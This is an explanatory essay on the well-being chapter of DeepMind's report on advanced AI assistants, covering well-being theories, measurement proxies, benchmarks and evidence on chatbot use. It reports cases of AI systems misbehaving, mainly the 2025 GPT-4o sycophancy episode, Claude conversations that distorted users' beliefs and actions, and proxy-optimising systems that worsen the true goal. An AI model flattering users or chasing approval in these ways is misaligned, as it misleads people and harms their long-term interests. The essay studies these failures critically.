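# User well-being in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

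## What does the chapter ask, and what does it take well-being to be?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a 274-page report on the moral and social questions that a new class of AI systems raises for users, developers and society. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published it on 19 April 2024. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and a few came from universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced it in a post of the same title, calling it one of the company's largest ethics foresight projects, which try to think through a technology's consequences before it is widely used.

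"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people direct in ordinary language. Its function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with the user's expectations. If a user asks for a dinner reservation, for example, the assistant might ask about cuisine and location, check the user's calendar, search the web and fill in the restaurant's booking form.

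This definition doesn't require an assistant to be good for its user, so one that does everything the user expects but leaves them worse off still counts as an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues considered a "moralised" definition, under which promoting the user's well-being could be part of being an assistant. They decided against it because people can reasonably disagree about which goals assistants may pursue.

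In the sixth chapter, Nenad Tomašev and seven colleagues ask how developers could build assistants that are aligned with users' well-being. They leave the effects on everyone else to other chapters. They start from the position that assistants should not harm a user's well-being, but say they are agnostic about whether assistants should also raise it above a baseline.

That agnosticism is imprecise, partly because the chapter doesn't define the baseline for judging harm. The baseline could be the user's life before the assistant arrived, the life the user would have had without it, or some decent minimum. An assistant that leaves a lonely person exactly as lonely as before does no harm by the first standard but might by the third. The report's fifth chapter, on aligning AI with human values, also leaves open whether removing harm amounts to promoting good. Even judging whether an assistant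 has harmed a person's well-being requires some idea of what well-being is.

### Three theories

Philosophers use "well-being" more broadly than health services do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* defines it as how well a person's life is going for that person, so giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. A theory of well-being covers only what is good for people in itself. It would leave out clean water, which matters a great deal to anyone's well-being but is good because of what it leads to.

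Tomašev and colleagues sort the answers into three families. This division comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Heathwood says in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that it has since become orthodox.

**Hedonism** is the theory that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. A friendship or a university degree is good for someone only to the extent that it brings pleasure or spares pain. The theory is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit pointed out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no single feeling. He proposed that what pleasures have in common is that people want them while having them.

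The chapter's main objection to hedonism is that it leaves out other goods, such as real accomplishment. This objection goes back to a thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), in which a person in a tank, with electrodes attached to the brain, could have any experience they liked and believe it was really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, and the machine would give them only the feeling of doing so. In 1989 he added the more realistic case of an artist who is proud of his work, his marriage and his children, and never finds out that critics laugh at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. The artist feels happy, but few parents would want that life for their child.

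According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), a hedonist has to accept that the experience machine would make life go better. A hedonist can still reply that refusing the machine shows what people want, which may not be what is best for them. Nozick also conceded that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses, so his argument applies more to spending a whole life in the machine than to using it occasionally.

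Tomašev and colleagues report two further complaints. The first is that hedonism seems to treat all pleasures alike, including cruel ones. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, but if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, then something besides pleasantness seems to add value. The second complaint is that nobody knows how to compare one person's pleasure with another's. Tomašev and colleagues reply on the hedonist's behalf that this is a difficulty for economists and policymakers and has little bearing on whether the theory is true. That is a fair philosophical reply, but it is less help to a developer choosing one design for millions of people.

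According to **desire theory**, well-being is getting what one wants, on some account of which wants count. The wanted thing must actually happen, whether or not the person feels satisfied. On this view, the deceived artist's life goes badly because he wanted real love and did not get it. Much of the theory's appeal is that each person has the final say over what is good for them.

Not every desire can count, though. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's life hardly goes better, so he considered a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life. He then imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of a drug whose injections are neither pleasant nor painful but create an overwhelming desire for another every morning. If well-being were the sum of satisfied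 desires, making someone an addict would benefit them. Parfit thought it more plausible to count only "global" desires, which concern one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Heathwood doubts the example. He argues that a person who still wants the injection while having it is presumably enjoying it, which makes the case much like looking forward to morning coffee.

The chapter draws a related distinction between revealed and ideal preferences, which matters more than any other for the design of assistants. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour, such as clicks or choices, suggests they want. Ideal preferences are what the person would want if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Developers can observe behaviour, but it also reflects habit, haste and ignorance. Ideal preferences are free of those faults, but nobody can observe them. They may also be a poor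 guide to what is good for the person. Parfit took from John Rawls the case of a man who knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If ideal preferences determine well-being, counting grass could be the best life for him.

Tomašev and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that good things often come as a surprise, before anyone has thought to want them. Desire theorists have a decent answer, which is to judge each option by the desires the person would have if they took it. Heathwood describes someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if they did. By this test, trying the meal is better for them. The test has a less welcome result in another of his examples, in which a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, plus a pill that gradually makes them want it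 all. Judged by the desires the pill creates, the new life is better. Heathwood accepts this, but admits that he would turn the offer down.

According to **objective list theory**, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The chapter's examples are pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships. Parfit's longer list of candidates includes rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His bad things include deception, manipulation and loss of liberty. A list theorist can simply say that the grass-counter's life lacks achievement, however much he likes it. Nozick is closer to this view than to desire theory. He wrote that connection with reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters.

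The chapter objects by asking what goes on the list, who decides, and whether it is permissible to disregard a person's preferences as misguided. A defender can treat the last question separately, because what is good for a person is a different matter from when others may act for that person's good. Friendship might be good for a recluse who does not want it, even if no one has the right to push it on him. The contents of the list are harder to defend. Theorists argue for them from cases, but some cases support the list and others count against it. For example, many people think knowledge or beauty would be no good to a person who took no enjoyment in them and did not care whether they continued.

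### One user, several verdicts

Suppose a man in his fifties spends two hours most evenings talking with his assistant. He enjoys it and wants to do it. Over a year he stops ringing his friends, and they stop ringing him. Is this good for him?

A hedonist would compare the pleasure and pain in this life with what he would have had otherwise, and would not count the lapsed friendships as a loss in themselves. If his friends mostly bored him, he may well be better off. The hedonist would judge him worse off if he eventually grew bored of the talks, or if he fell ill at seventy and minded having nobody to sit with him.

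For a desire theorist, the answer depends on which desires count. His revealed preferences favour the assistant, since he opens it every night and does not pick up the phone. His ideal preferences depend on whether he would have chosen these evenings had he known from the start that he would lose his friends. If the thought would have dismayed him, the evenings are bad for him by that standard, even though he wanted each one at the time. It also matters what he wants from the talks. Perhaps he wants conversation, which he gets. But if he wants somebody to care about him, and nothing in the assistant does, that desire is unmet however the talks feel, and his position is uncomfortably close to that of Nozick's artist.

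A list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say he has lost something, whatever he feels about it. The pleasure of the evenings and anything he learns from them may still count in their favour. The verdict could change depending on whether the old friendships were deep or just habitual, and whether talking with an assistant can amount to a deep relationship at all.

The theories disagree most if he is content, stays content and would choose the same again with full information. Then the hedonist and the desire theorist probably have no complaint, but the list theorist does. Such people may be uncommon. Heathwood observes that the theories agree about most actual lives, because people tend to want and enjoy the things on the lists. Someone who drifted out of all his friendships would usually come to mind the loss, and all three theorists could then call the change bad. The developer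 can't tell from the usage logs whether a user will stay content or come to regret the change.

Parfit ended his appendix with a possibility that the chapter does not discuss, which is that what is good for people may be engaging in worthwhile things while strongly wanting to be engaged in them. Philosophers now call this a hybrid theory. On Parfit's version, the man would gain little from pleasant evenings with nothing worthwhile in them, or from dutiful dinners with friends he no longer wanted to see. An assistant built on that idea would aim to help him enjoy his friends again, an aim that none of the three theories supplies by itself. Heathwood thinks the threefold division may also leave out views that tie well-being to a person's values, as distinct from mere desires. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's scheme and proposes a broader classification to replace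 it.

### Why the chapter endorses no theory

Tomašev and colleagues do not choose a single philosophical theory of well-being. They also draw on psychology and social science. Proponents of self-determination theory hold that people do badly when they lack autonomy, competence or connection with others, and other research examines how income, culture, politics and environment affect how people fare. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that well-being is too complex for a single formula, and that developers who want to improve it must be open about their assumptions. The second of the chapter's six recommendations is to "adopt a clear and context-dependent understanding of well-being" and to avoid imposing one universal conception on users from different cultures and demographic groups.

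The demand for clarity is well founded, because a designer cannot stay neutral. As the chapter says, any measure of well-being carries assumptions about what well-being is. A team that counts smiles leans towards hedonism, and one that counts repeat visits leans towards revealed preferences. Combining several measures is not neutral either, since somebody has to set the weights. Letting each user choose the measure does not solve the problem if the reason is that the user's choice settles what is good for them, since that is again close to desire theory.

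Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) had already made much the same point in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, which applies the same three theories to systems that infer what users want. The paper includes a fictional dialogue among executives whose product suggests what three billion people should do next. The chief executive insists that the company remain "a neutral platform". His colleagues then propose three kinds of measure: how much users engage with options they say they prefer, how much they regret on reflection, and how well their lives match what wiser people or experts recommend. Each proposal assumes a view of the good life, and the other executives attack it for that assumption. The dialogue is satire, not evidence about real companies, but the point that each measure assumes such a view is a logical one and does not depend on that evidence.

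Tomašev and colleagues in effect rule out the crudest form of desire theory, on which flourishing is just getting what one currently prefers. They warn that a user's preferences may conflict with what will make that user flourish, which could not happen if that theory were true. Their warning is still compatible with the version of desire theory that appeals to ideal preferences.

The theories agree about some cases, such as severe pain or isolation that a person hates, and there a developer can act without choosing among them. When they disagree, as they do about the contented man with no friends, the developer would have to say which theory the product follows.

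The recommendation that the understanding also be context-dependent could mean two things. The weaker reading is that different things make different people's lives go well. This is compatible with all three theories. A hedonist, for example, can accept that a long family dinner delights one person and exhausts another. A developer could then adopt a single theory and vary only what the assistant does. The stronger reading is that what well-being consists in differs from group to group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is instead that one account fits everyone, although some philosophers have argued for separate theories for groups such as children and adults. The chapter's evidence about culture and circumstance supports the weaker reading. The chapter gives no argument for the stronger one, which would require a developer to have a separate theory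 for each group of users and a defensible way of deciding who belongs to which group.

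## How could an assistant tell whether a user's life is going well?

No instrument measures pleasure or the depth of a friendship, so Tomašev and colleagues conclude that developers will need proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what nobody can observe. Researchers mainly use people's own reports of how their lives are going and facts that others can check, such as income, education and spending.

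### Asking people and looking at their circumstances

Close to 90% of member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) divide subjective well-being into how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and eudaimonia, roughly the sense that life has meaning and purpose.

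The answers to these questions can differ. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) reports on a survey of 909 working women in Texas. The balance of good over bad feelings during a day had a correlation of only 0.38 with life satisfaction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. An assistant that asks about today's mood could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asks about life as a whole. Answers to the same question can also change within weeks. When 218 Texan women answered the life satisfaction question twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.59, compared with about 0.90 for typical questions about education or earnings. Such changes largely average out in a national survey, but an assistant has only one user to study, although it can ask her many times.

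Facts about a person's circumstances are steadier, but they may have little to do with well-being. A proxy has high *construct validity* if it relates closely to what it stands for, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that developers often have to trade this against ease of measurement. Income is easy to record, but in the Texas survey it had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction and 0.06 with mood on the day, so it accounted for about 4% of the differences in satisfaction and almost none of those in mood. Such indicators also aren't fully independent of what people say, because researchers often choose them for their link to self-reports.

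### A measure with a theory built in

The chapter uses the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state, as its example of a measure that assumes a view of well-being. Kahneman and Krueger proposed it because people use rating scales differently. If Jim calls himself "very satisfied" and Tim says "satisfied", Jim may be happier, or Tim may just avoid strong words. For the U-index, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strongly they felt various emotions in each, from 0 to 6. An episode is unpleasant if the strongest negative feeling is rated higher than the strongest positive one. It doesn't matter if Tim only uses the numbers from 2 to 4, as long as he uses them the same way for good and bad feelings. By this measure, women surveyed in Texas spent 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state.

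The index counts only feelings, as hedonism does, and gives mild irritation the same weight as despair if each is the strongest feeling of the hour. A woman who spends a month at her dying father's bedside would score badly, and an assistant built to improve her score would suggest fewer visits. The man who talks to his assistant every evening while his friendships lapse would probably score well. Tomašev and colleagues report the objection that relieving suffering leaves out meaning and personal growth. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) said they had not attempted a comprehensive measure of well-being. That is a fair defence of the index as a statistic, but it doesn't justify making the index an assistant's goal.

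Kahneman and Krueger thought the index especially suitable for comparing countries. This depends on each person, in every country, rating pleasant and unpleasant feelings on the same scale. Where people think it boastful to report great happiness but acceptable to admit worry, more episodes will be classed as unpleasant even if the days feel the same as elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues raise the general problem that people with equivalent experiences may report them differently and people with different experiences may give the same answer. Switching to observable indicators doesn't remove this problem, since spending, for instance, matters more to some groups than to others.

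An assistant might estimate a user's satisfaction from what it already knows about them, without asking. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Compared with people's own ratings on a ten-point scale, simple regression formulas were off by 1.37 points on average, and four language models were off by 1.57 to 1.80. These were fairly small models of the time, and current ones may do better. The pattern of errors is more worrying than their size, because the models did worst on the least satisfied people, whom an assistant would most need to notice. They also understated the differences between countries and overstated how much poor health lowers satisfaction.

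### What a correlation of 0.45 is worth

In a footnote to the chapter, Tomašev and colleagues caution that health may be a weaker proxy for well-being than one might expect, even towards the end of life, when so much else depends on it. They cite a study in which illness explained only 20% of the variance in reported well-being, a measure of how much people's reports differ. If the relation is linear, the share explained is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about 0.45 in magnitude (√0.20).

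Someone whose health is two standard deviations above average is healthier than roughly 98% of people. Given a correlation of 0.45 between health and well-being, their expected well-being is 2 × 0.45, or about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Individuals vary widely around that figure, with a standard deviation of √0.80, or 0.89, because health leaves about 80% of the variance in well-being unexplained. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about one in six of these people still has below-average well-being.

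Now suppose an assistant optimises health alone, and suppose, generously, that the whole correlation reflects health causing well-being. Let H be health and E be everything else that affects reported well-being, W, with each measured in standard deviations and E unrelated to H:

W = 0.45H + 0.89E

A regime of early nights, strict meals and training that raises H by 2 adds about 0.9 to W. If the regime also replaces dinners with friends and lowers E by 1, W drops by about 0.9, leaving the user no better off even though the assistant records a large success. If E falls further, the user is worse off, but the assistant has no measurement that would give it a reason to stop.

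The footnote simplifies its source. In *The role of morbidity for proxy-reported well-being*, Gerlach, Ram and colleagues (2017) studied 1,776 people using bereaved informants' descriptions of their last year of life. Several illness factors together explained *less than* 20% of the variance in reported well-being, so the correlation in that study was at most 0.45. Such accounts are noisy. *Late-Life Depressive Symptoms, Religiousness, and Mood in the Last Week of Life* cites evidence that informants' reports of depressed mood may match poorly with the person's own. This noise weakens the correlation, so health may matter more than the figure suggests, and some of the equation's "everything else" is measurement error.

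Evidence from real people also suggests that physical function and psychological well-being are loosely linked. In a Swedish study of older adults, *Trajectories of Physical Function and Behavioral, Psychological, and Social Well-Being*, 45.6% of those under 78 with low physical function had high psychological well-being, compared with 56.8% of those with high function.

The assumption about causes is generous because most measures of well-being rest on correlations alone. In the Texas survey, sleep quality correlated with life satisfaction at about 0.3. Good sleep may improve life, but debt can also make a person both sleepless and unhappy, and an assistant that dims her lights at ten would not reduce her debt. Tomašev and colleagues say that developers may have to try interventions and learn from the results, since past data alone may not show what causes what.

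Even a sound correlation can fail once a system optimises for it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as something that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, as average speed correlates with short commutes among human drivers. In simulations that included traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose control, systems trained only on the proxy did worse on the true goal than the ordinary behaviour they started from. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour can guarantee a minimum level of improvement, and that the penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker. An assistant guided by health should therefore make modest suggestions that stay close to how the user already lives. But to set the penalty properly, a developer would need to know the correlation with well-being itself, and 0.45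 is at best a correlation with what people report.

### The data an assistant would need, and the chapter's remedies

To calculate a U-index, an assistant would need to know how its user felt during each part of the day. To learn anything from the result, it would also need to know what she was doing and with whom. Tomašev and colleagues list wearables, phones, other sensors, conversations and direct questions as possible sources, along with data on income and health. Together these come close to a full record of her life, and they also cover the lives of friends who never agreed to take part. The fifth recommendation is for methods that integrate "rich data" while respecting privacy, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. They will conflict, because one of the chapter's main remedies for poor proxies is to use more proxies, which requires more data about the user.

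How much it helps to add proxies depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose each proxy has a correlation of 0.45 with well-being and their errors are unrelated. The average of four proxies then has a correlation of 0.71 with well-being, and the average of ten has a correlation of 0.85. But if all the proxies share half of their error variance, the correlation can't rise above 0.58, however many are averaged. Shared errors are likely when most of the data come from one person, who may make everything sound better than it is.

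The chapter also recommends using participatory and democratic methods to revise proxies for well-being. These methods give people a say in what developers measure and could reveal that a community finds a measure absurd. But they can't show that the revised proxies track well-being unless people's considered judgement determines what is good for them, as some desire theorists hold.

Monitoring, the sixth recommendation, also uses proxies, so it can only reveal a decline in what someone thought to measure. It can also miss obvious warning signs. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which alerts parents when a child might be in serious danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests of it by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. No alert went out when a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm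 for 15 minutes, or during other test conversations that lasted up to an hour. Staged conversations don't show how often alerts fail in ordinary use. Still, a child who says she is in danger should be much easier to detect than an adult whose life is slowly narrowing.

Tomašev and colleagues want psychologists and social scientists to take a leading role in designing principles and metrics. They would know that income is a weak proxy for well-being and that the U-index leaves things out, but they could not settle which theory of well-being is right. The remedies therefore reduce the problem without solving it, and Tomašev and colleagues claim only that they may "at least partially mitigate" some of the issues.

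### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

Two recent benchmarks try to test whether AI models support human flourishing. The larger is ImpactBench, which a team led by the MIT Media Lab released in 2026 and which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks, and each metric covers one behaviour, classed as good or bad. For each metric, AI models write three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user, with a hidden goal of putting the tested model under pressure, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour occurred. Six scenarios per metric and ten tested models give 48,540 conversations.

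In the MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the tested models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviours in only 16.3% of cases. One model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying the whole essay. In emotional conversations, models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. These results come from stress tests, so they don't show how often the behaviours occur in everyday use.

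The judge model agreed with the majority of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of reviewed cases. The experts agreed less with one another, scoring from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the metric, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that putting experts in charge would still leave many disagreements.

Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulated users more cooperative and often more generous in their ratings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English worst. *SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), had more encouraging results, with ratings from the best simulators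 correlating at 0.7 with human ratings on maths tutoring and document writing. ImpactBench instructs its simulated users to push, so too much cooperation may matter less there, but a simulated user still has no life that could go better or worse over the following year.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which uses 1,229 single questions across seven dimensions, such as relationships, meaning and health. Judge models score the open-ended answers against a rubric of 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. A harmful answer loses 100 points and the best possible total is 32.5, so one harmful element outweighs all the points an answer can earn. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score in mid-2025, at 72 out of 100.

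More than three-quarters of the benchmark's questions have a fixed correct answer, and the health ones come from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. Hilliard and colleagues say the mix mainly reflects which datasets were available. This is an example of the trade-off between validity and convenience that the chapter describes, since a model can know anatomy and still give advice that nobody could follow. The benchmark is also an objective list, and one of its entries is disputed. Six of the seven dimensions follow the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and treats religious community as a path to flourishing, not a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added the seventh, faith and spirituality. o3 scored 43 on that dimension, and whether that is a failing depends on whether faith belongs on the list.

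Both benchmarks score what models write, whereas the chapter calls for data from and about users, proxies with empirical support, and metrics that track the consequences of use after release. A good answer improves someone's life only if they act on it and it suits their circumstances. Hilliard and colleagues accept that it would take a study that follows people over time to show whether they flourish because of a model's advice. The MIT Media Lab likewise calls its metrics "behavioral proxies" and says linking them to real outcomes is an essential next step.

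The benchmarks are still useful for finding faults before release without collecting anyone's personal data. But a developer has little basis for treating a high score as evidence that users are doing well. Neither team gives a figure for how closely its benchmark follows reported well-being, whereas at least a rough one exists for health.

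## Why might an assistant that gives people what they want leave them worse off?

Proxies matter most when developers train assistants on them. An assistant that learns from clicks and ratings gets no reward for improving parts of a user's life that those measures miss. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such an assistant may satisfy people's immediate wants at the expense of their long-term well-being.

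### How approval becomes a training target

The precedent is the recommender system, software that picks the next video, post or product for a user to see. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman treat such a system as an agent that receives a reward when the user does something, such as clicking. The system detects a click within seconds, but the effects of a year's viewing appear slowly and are mixed up with everything else in the person's life. The system seldom receives any information about those effects, so it gets better at producing clicks.

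Assistants learn in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The ratings record people's revealed preferences when they rate an answer. Companies also have a commercial reason to please people in the moment, since people who like a product use it more and are more likely to pay for it. If gratifying answers earn higher ratings than useful ones, training will make the assistant more gratifying, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

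Tomašev and colleagues think this is especially likely where companies make money from products that people like and use, rather than ones that are good for them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, acknowledges the danger in a post on emotional uses of its product, saying it wants to avoid AI that exploits users' emotions for engagement or revenue. The post is not evidence that any company has acted on this incentive. A business that sells subscriptions also loses money if its customers decide after six months that the product has wasted their time. But this only protects customers from harms they notice and trace back to the assistant.

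The chapter accepts that what is good for someone in the short term is often good for them in the long term too. For example, someone who asks how to unblock a sink and gets clear instructions is pleased at once and still pleased a month later. The argument applies only when short-term and long-term good differ.

Relationships without friction may be one case where giving people what they want leaves them worse off. Gabriel and colleagues discuss them in the report's eleventh chapter, on relationships between people and assistants. Friends have opinions, flaws and needs of their own, and people mature partly by dealing with them. An assistant that adapts to its user and aims for engagement does not require this. Every conversation with it may be easier than one with a friend, while the user gets less practice at compromising or taking criticism, a loss that ratings of single conversations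 could not measure.

### A flattering reply and a candid one

Which of two replies users rate higher can depend on when developers ask them. Suppose a woman shows her assistant a plan to leave her job and open a café. The assistant could call the plan inspired, or it could point out that her rent estimate is too low. In this invented example, users in her position rate the flattering reply 4.6 out of 5 immediately but 2.9 a month later, when the bank has turned them down. They rate the candid reply 4.1 immediately and 4.0 a month later.

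Let w be the weight that training gives to the immediate rating, and 1 − w the weight of the later one. The flattering reply wins if

4.6w + 2.9(1 − w) > 4.1w + 4.0(1 − w)

which simplifies to 0.5w > 1.1(1 − w), or w > 0.6875. Flattery wins only if the immediate rating carries more than about 69% of the weight. A developer who collects only immediate ratings has set w to 100%.

Asking again a month later may not be enough, because many people won't answer. If everyone rates the reply immediately, a fraction r rates it again later, and the developer pools all the ratings, the immediate ones carry 1/(1 + r) of the weight. Flattery then gets the higher pooled rating whenever fewer than about 45% of users reply to the second request. At a response rate of 28%, for instance, the immediate ratings would carry 78% of the weight. The developer would have to count each late rating more heavily, and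 hope that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

The later rating is also an imperfect measure of well-being. A woman whose café succeeds by luck may rate bad advice highly. A hedonist would also weigh the month of happy anticipation that flattery produced against the disappointment that followed. But she knows more when she gives the later rating, so it is somewhat closer to her ideal preferences.

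### Sycophancy in released assistants

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.

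The episode is good evidence that ratings can favour agreeable answers, that training on them can make a model more agreeable, and that a company can let immediate approval outweigh its testers' doubts. It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The episode also doesn't show whether anyone's life went worse as a result. The quick withdrawal after public complaints suggests that flattery does harm companies when users can recognise it, though a subtler version might have lasted longer.

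Research on Claude offers evidence that users can approve of responses they later regret. Anthropic used an AI model to examine about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming someone's self-diagnosis without caveats, or writing an entire message to an ex-partner. Severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline where users seemed to have acted on distorted values or sent the messages Claude wrote, and one of these users wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition".

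The reversal resembles the café example, but it compares different conversations rather than the same person's ratings at two times. People who rate conversations are also probably not typical users. The exception to the pattern is a bigger problem for using later ratings as a fix, because users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations favourably. Waiting a month to ask for ratings would not help a developer if users still held those beliefs.

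Developers can reduce sycophancy while still using feedback. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on data about personal guidance, and reports that the model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about their relationships. The improvement carried over to other subjects.

### When users adapt to the assistant

Tomašev and colleagues describe a second problem, co-adaptation, in which users change to suit the assistant while it learns to satisfy them. They cite an experiment in which Smith and Kantor (2008) gave some people deliberately worsened versions of a search engine. These people succeeded in their searches as often as those using the original, because they changed how they searched. A company that tracked only success rates would have concluded that all the versions were equally good.

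Suppose an assistant plans a man's weekends, and its developer tracks how many of its suggestions he accepts. He accepts half in January and nine in ten by December. The assistant may have learned his tastes, or he may have given up proposing the hill walks it always scheduled badly and come to expect less from a weekend. The metric rises by the same amount either way. If the developer trains the assistant on his acceptances, it will offer more of what he has settled for, and he will choose from a narrower range. Researchers on recommender systems call this a degenerate feedback loop.

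Desire theorists have particular trouble with this case. If the man now truly wants the weekends he gets, a theory that counts only his present desires implies that nothing is wrong, much as it would favour Heathwood's billionaire once the pill had taken effect. Even asking him what he wants on reflection may not help, since the assistant has helped shape the wants he reflects on. To find out whether his life has improved, a developer needs a comparison from outside the relationship, such as how similar people fare without the assistant.

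### What happens to people who use assistants

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lacked that comparison. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes as loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

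After controlling for daily usage, Fang and colleagues found that participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent by the end, and to socialise less. But they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more.

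The engaging voice is the part of the trial closest to the chapter's argument, because participants were randomly assigned to it. People given this voice did not clearly do worse than those given the neutral voice, although they should have if engaging design were harmful in itself. Both voices seemed to have some advantage over text among light users, and the advantage faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns models that companies train towards approval over long periods, because the researchers only varied how an existing model spoke.

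Four weeks may be too short to show longer-term effects. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot over a week. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt caring, but on most days it was lower still among people who had just used the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with humans. Together, the studies are consistent with companion chatbots making people feel better at first and worse later. But the studies involve different people, only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users answered the second survey, and the link over the year is a correlation.

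The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that took assistants away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face and reported more social support, without a significant change in working time. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

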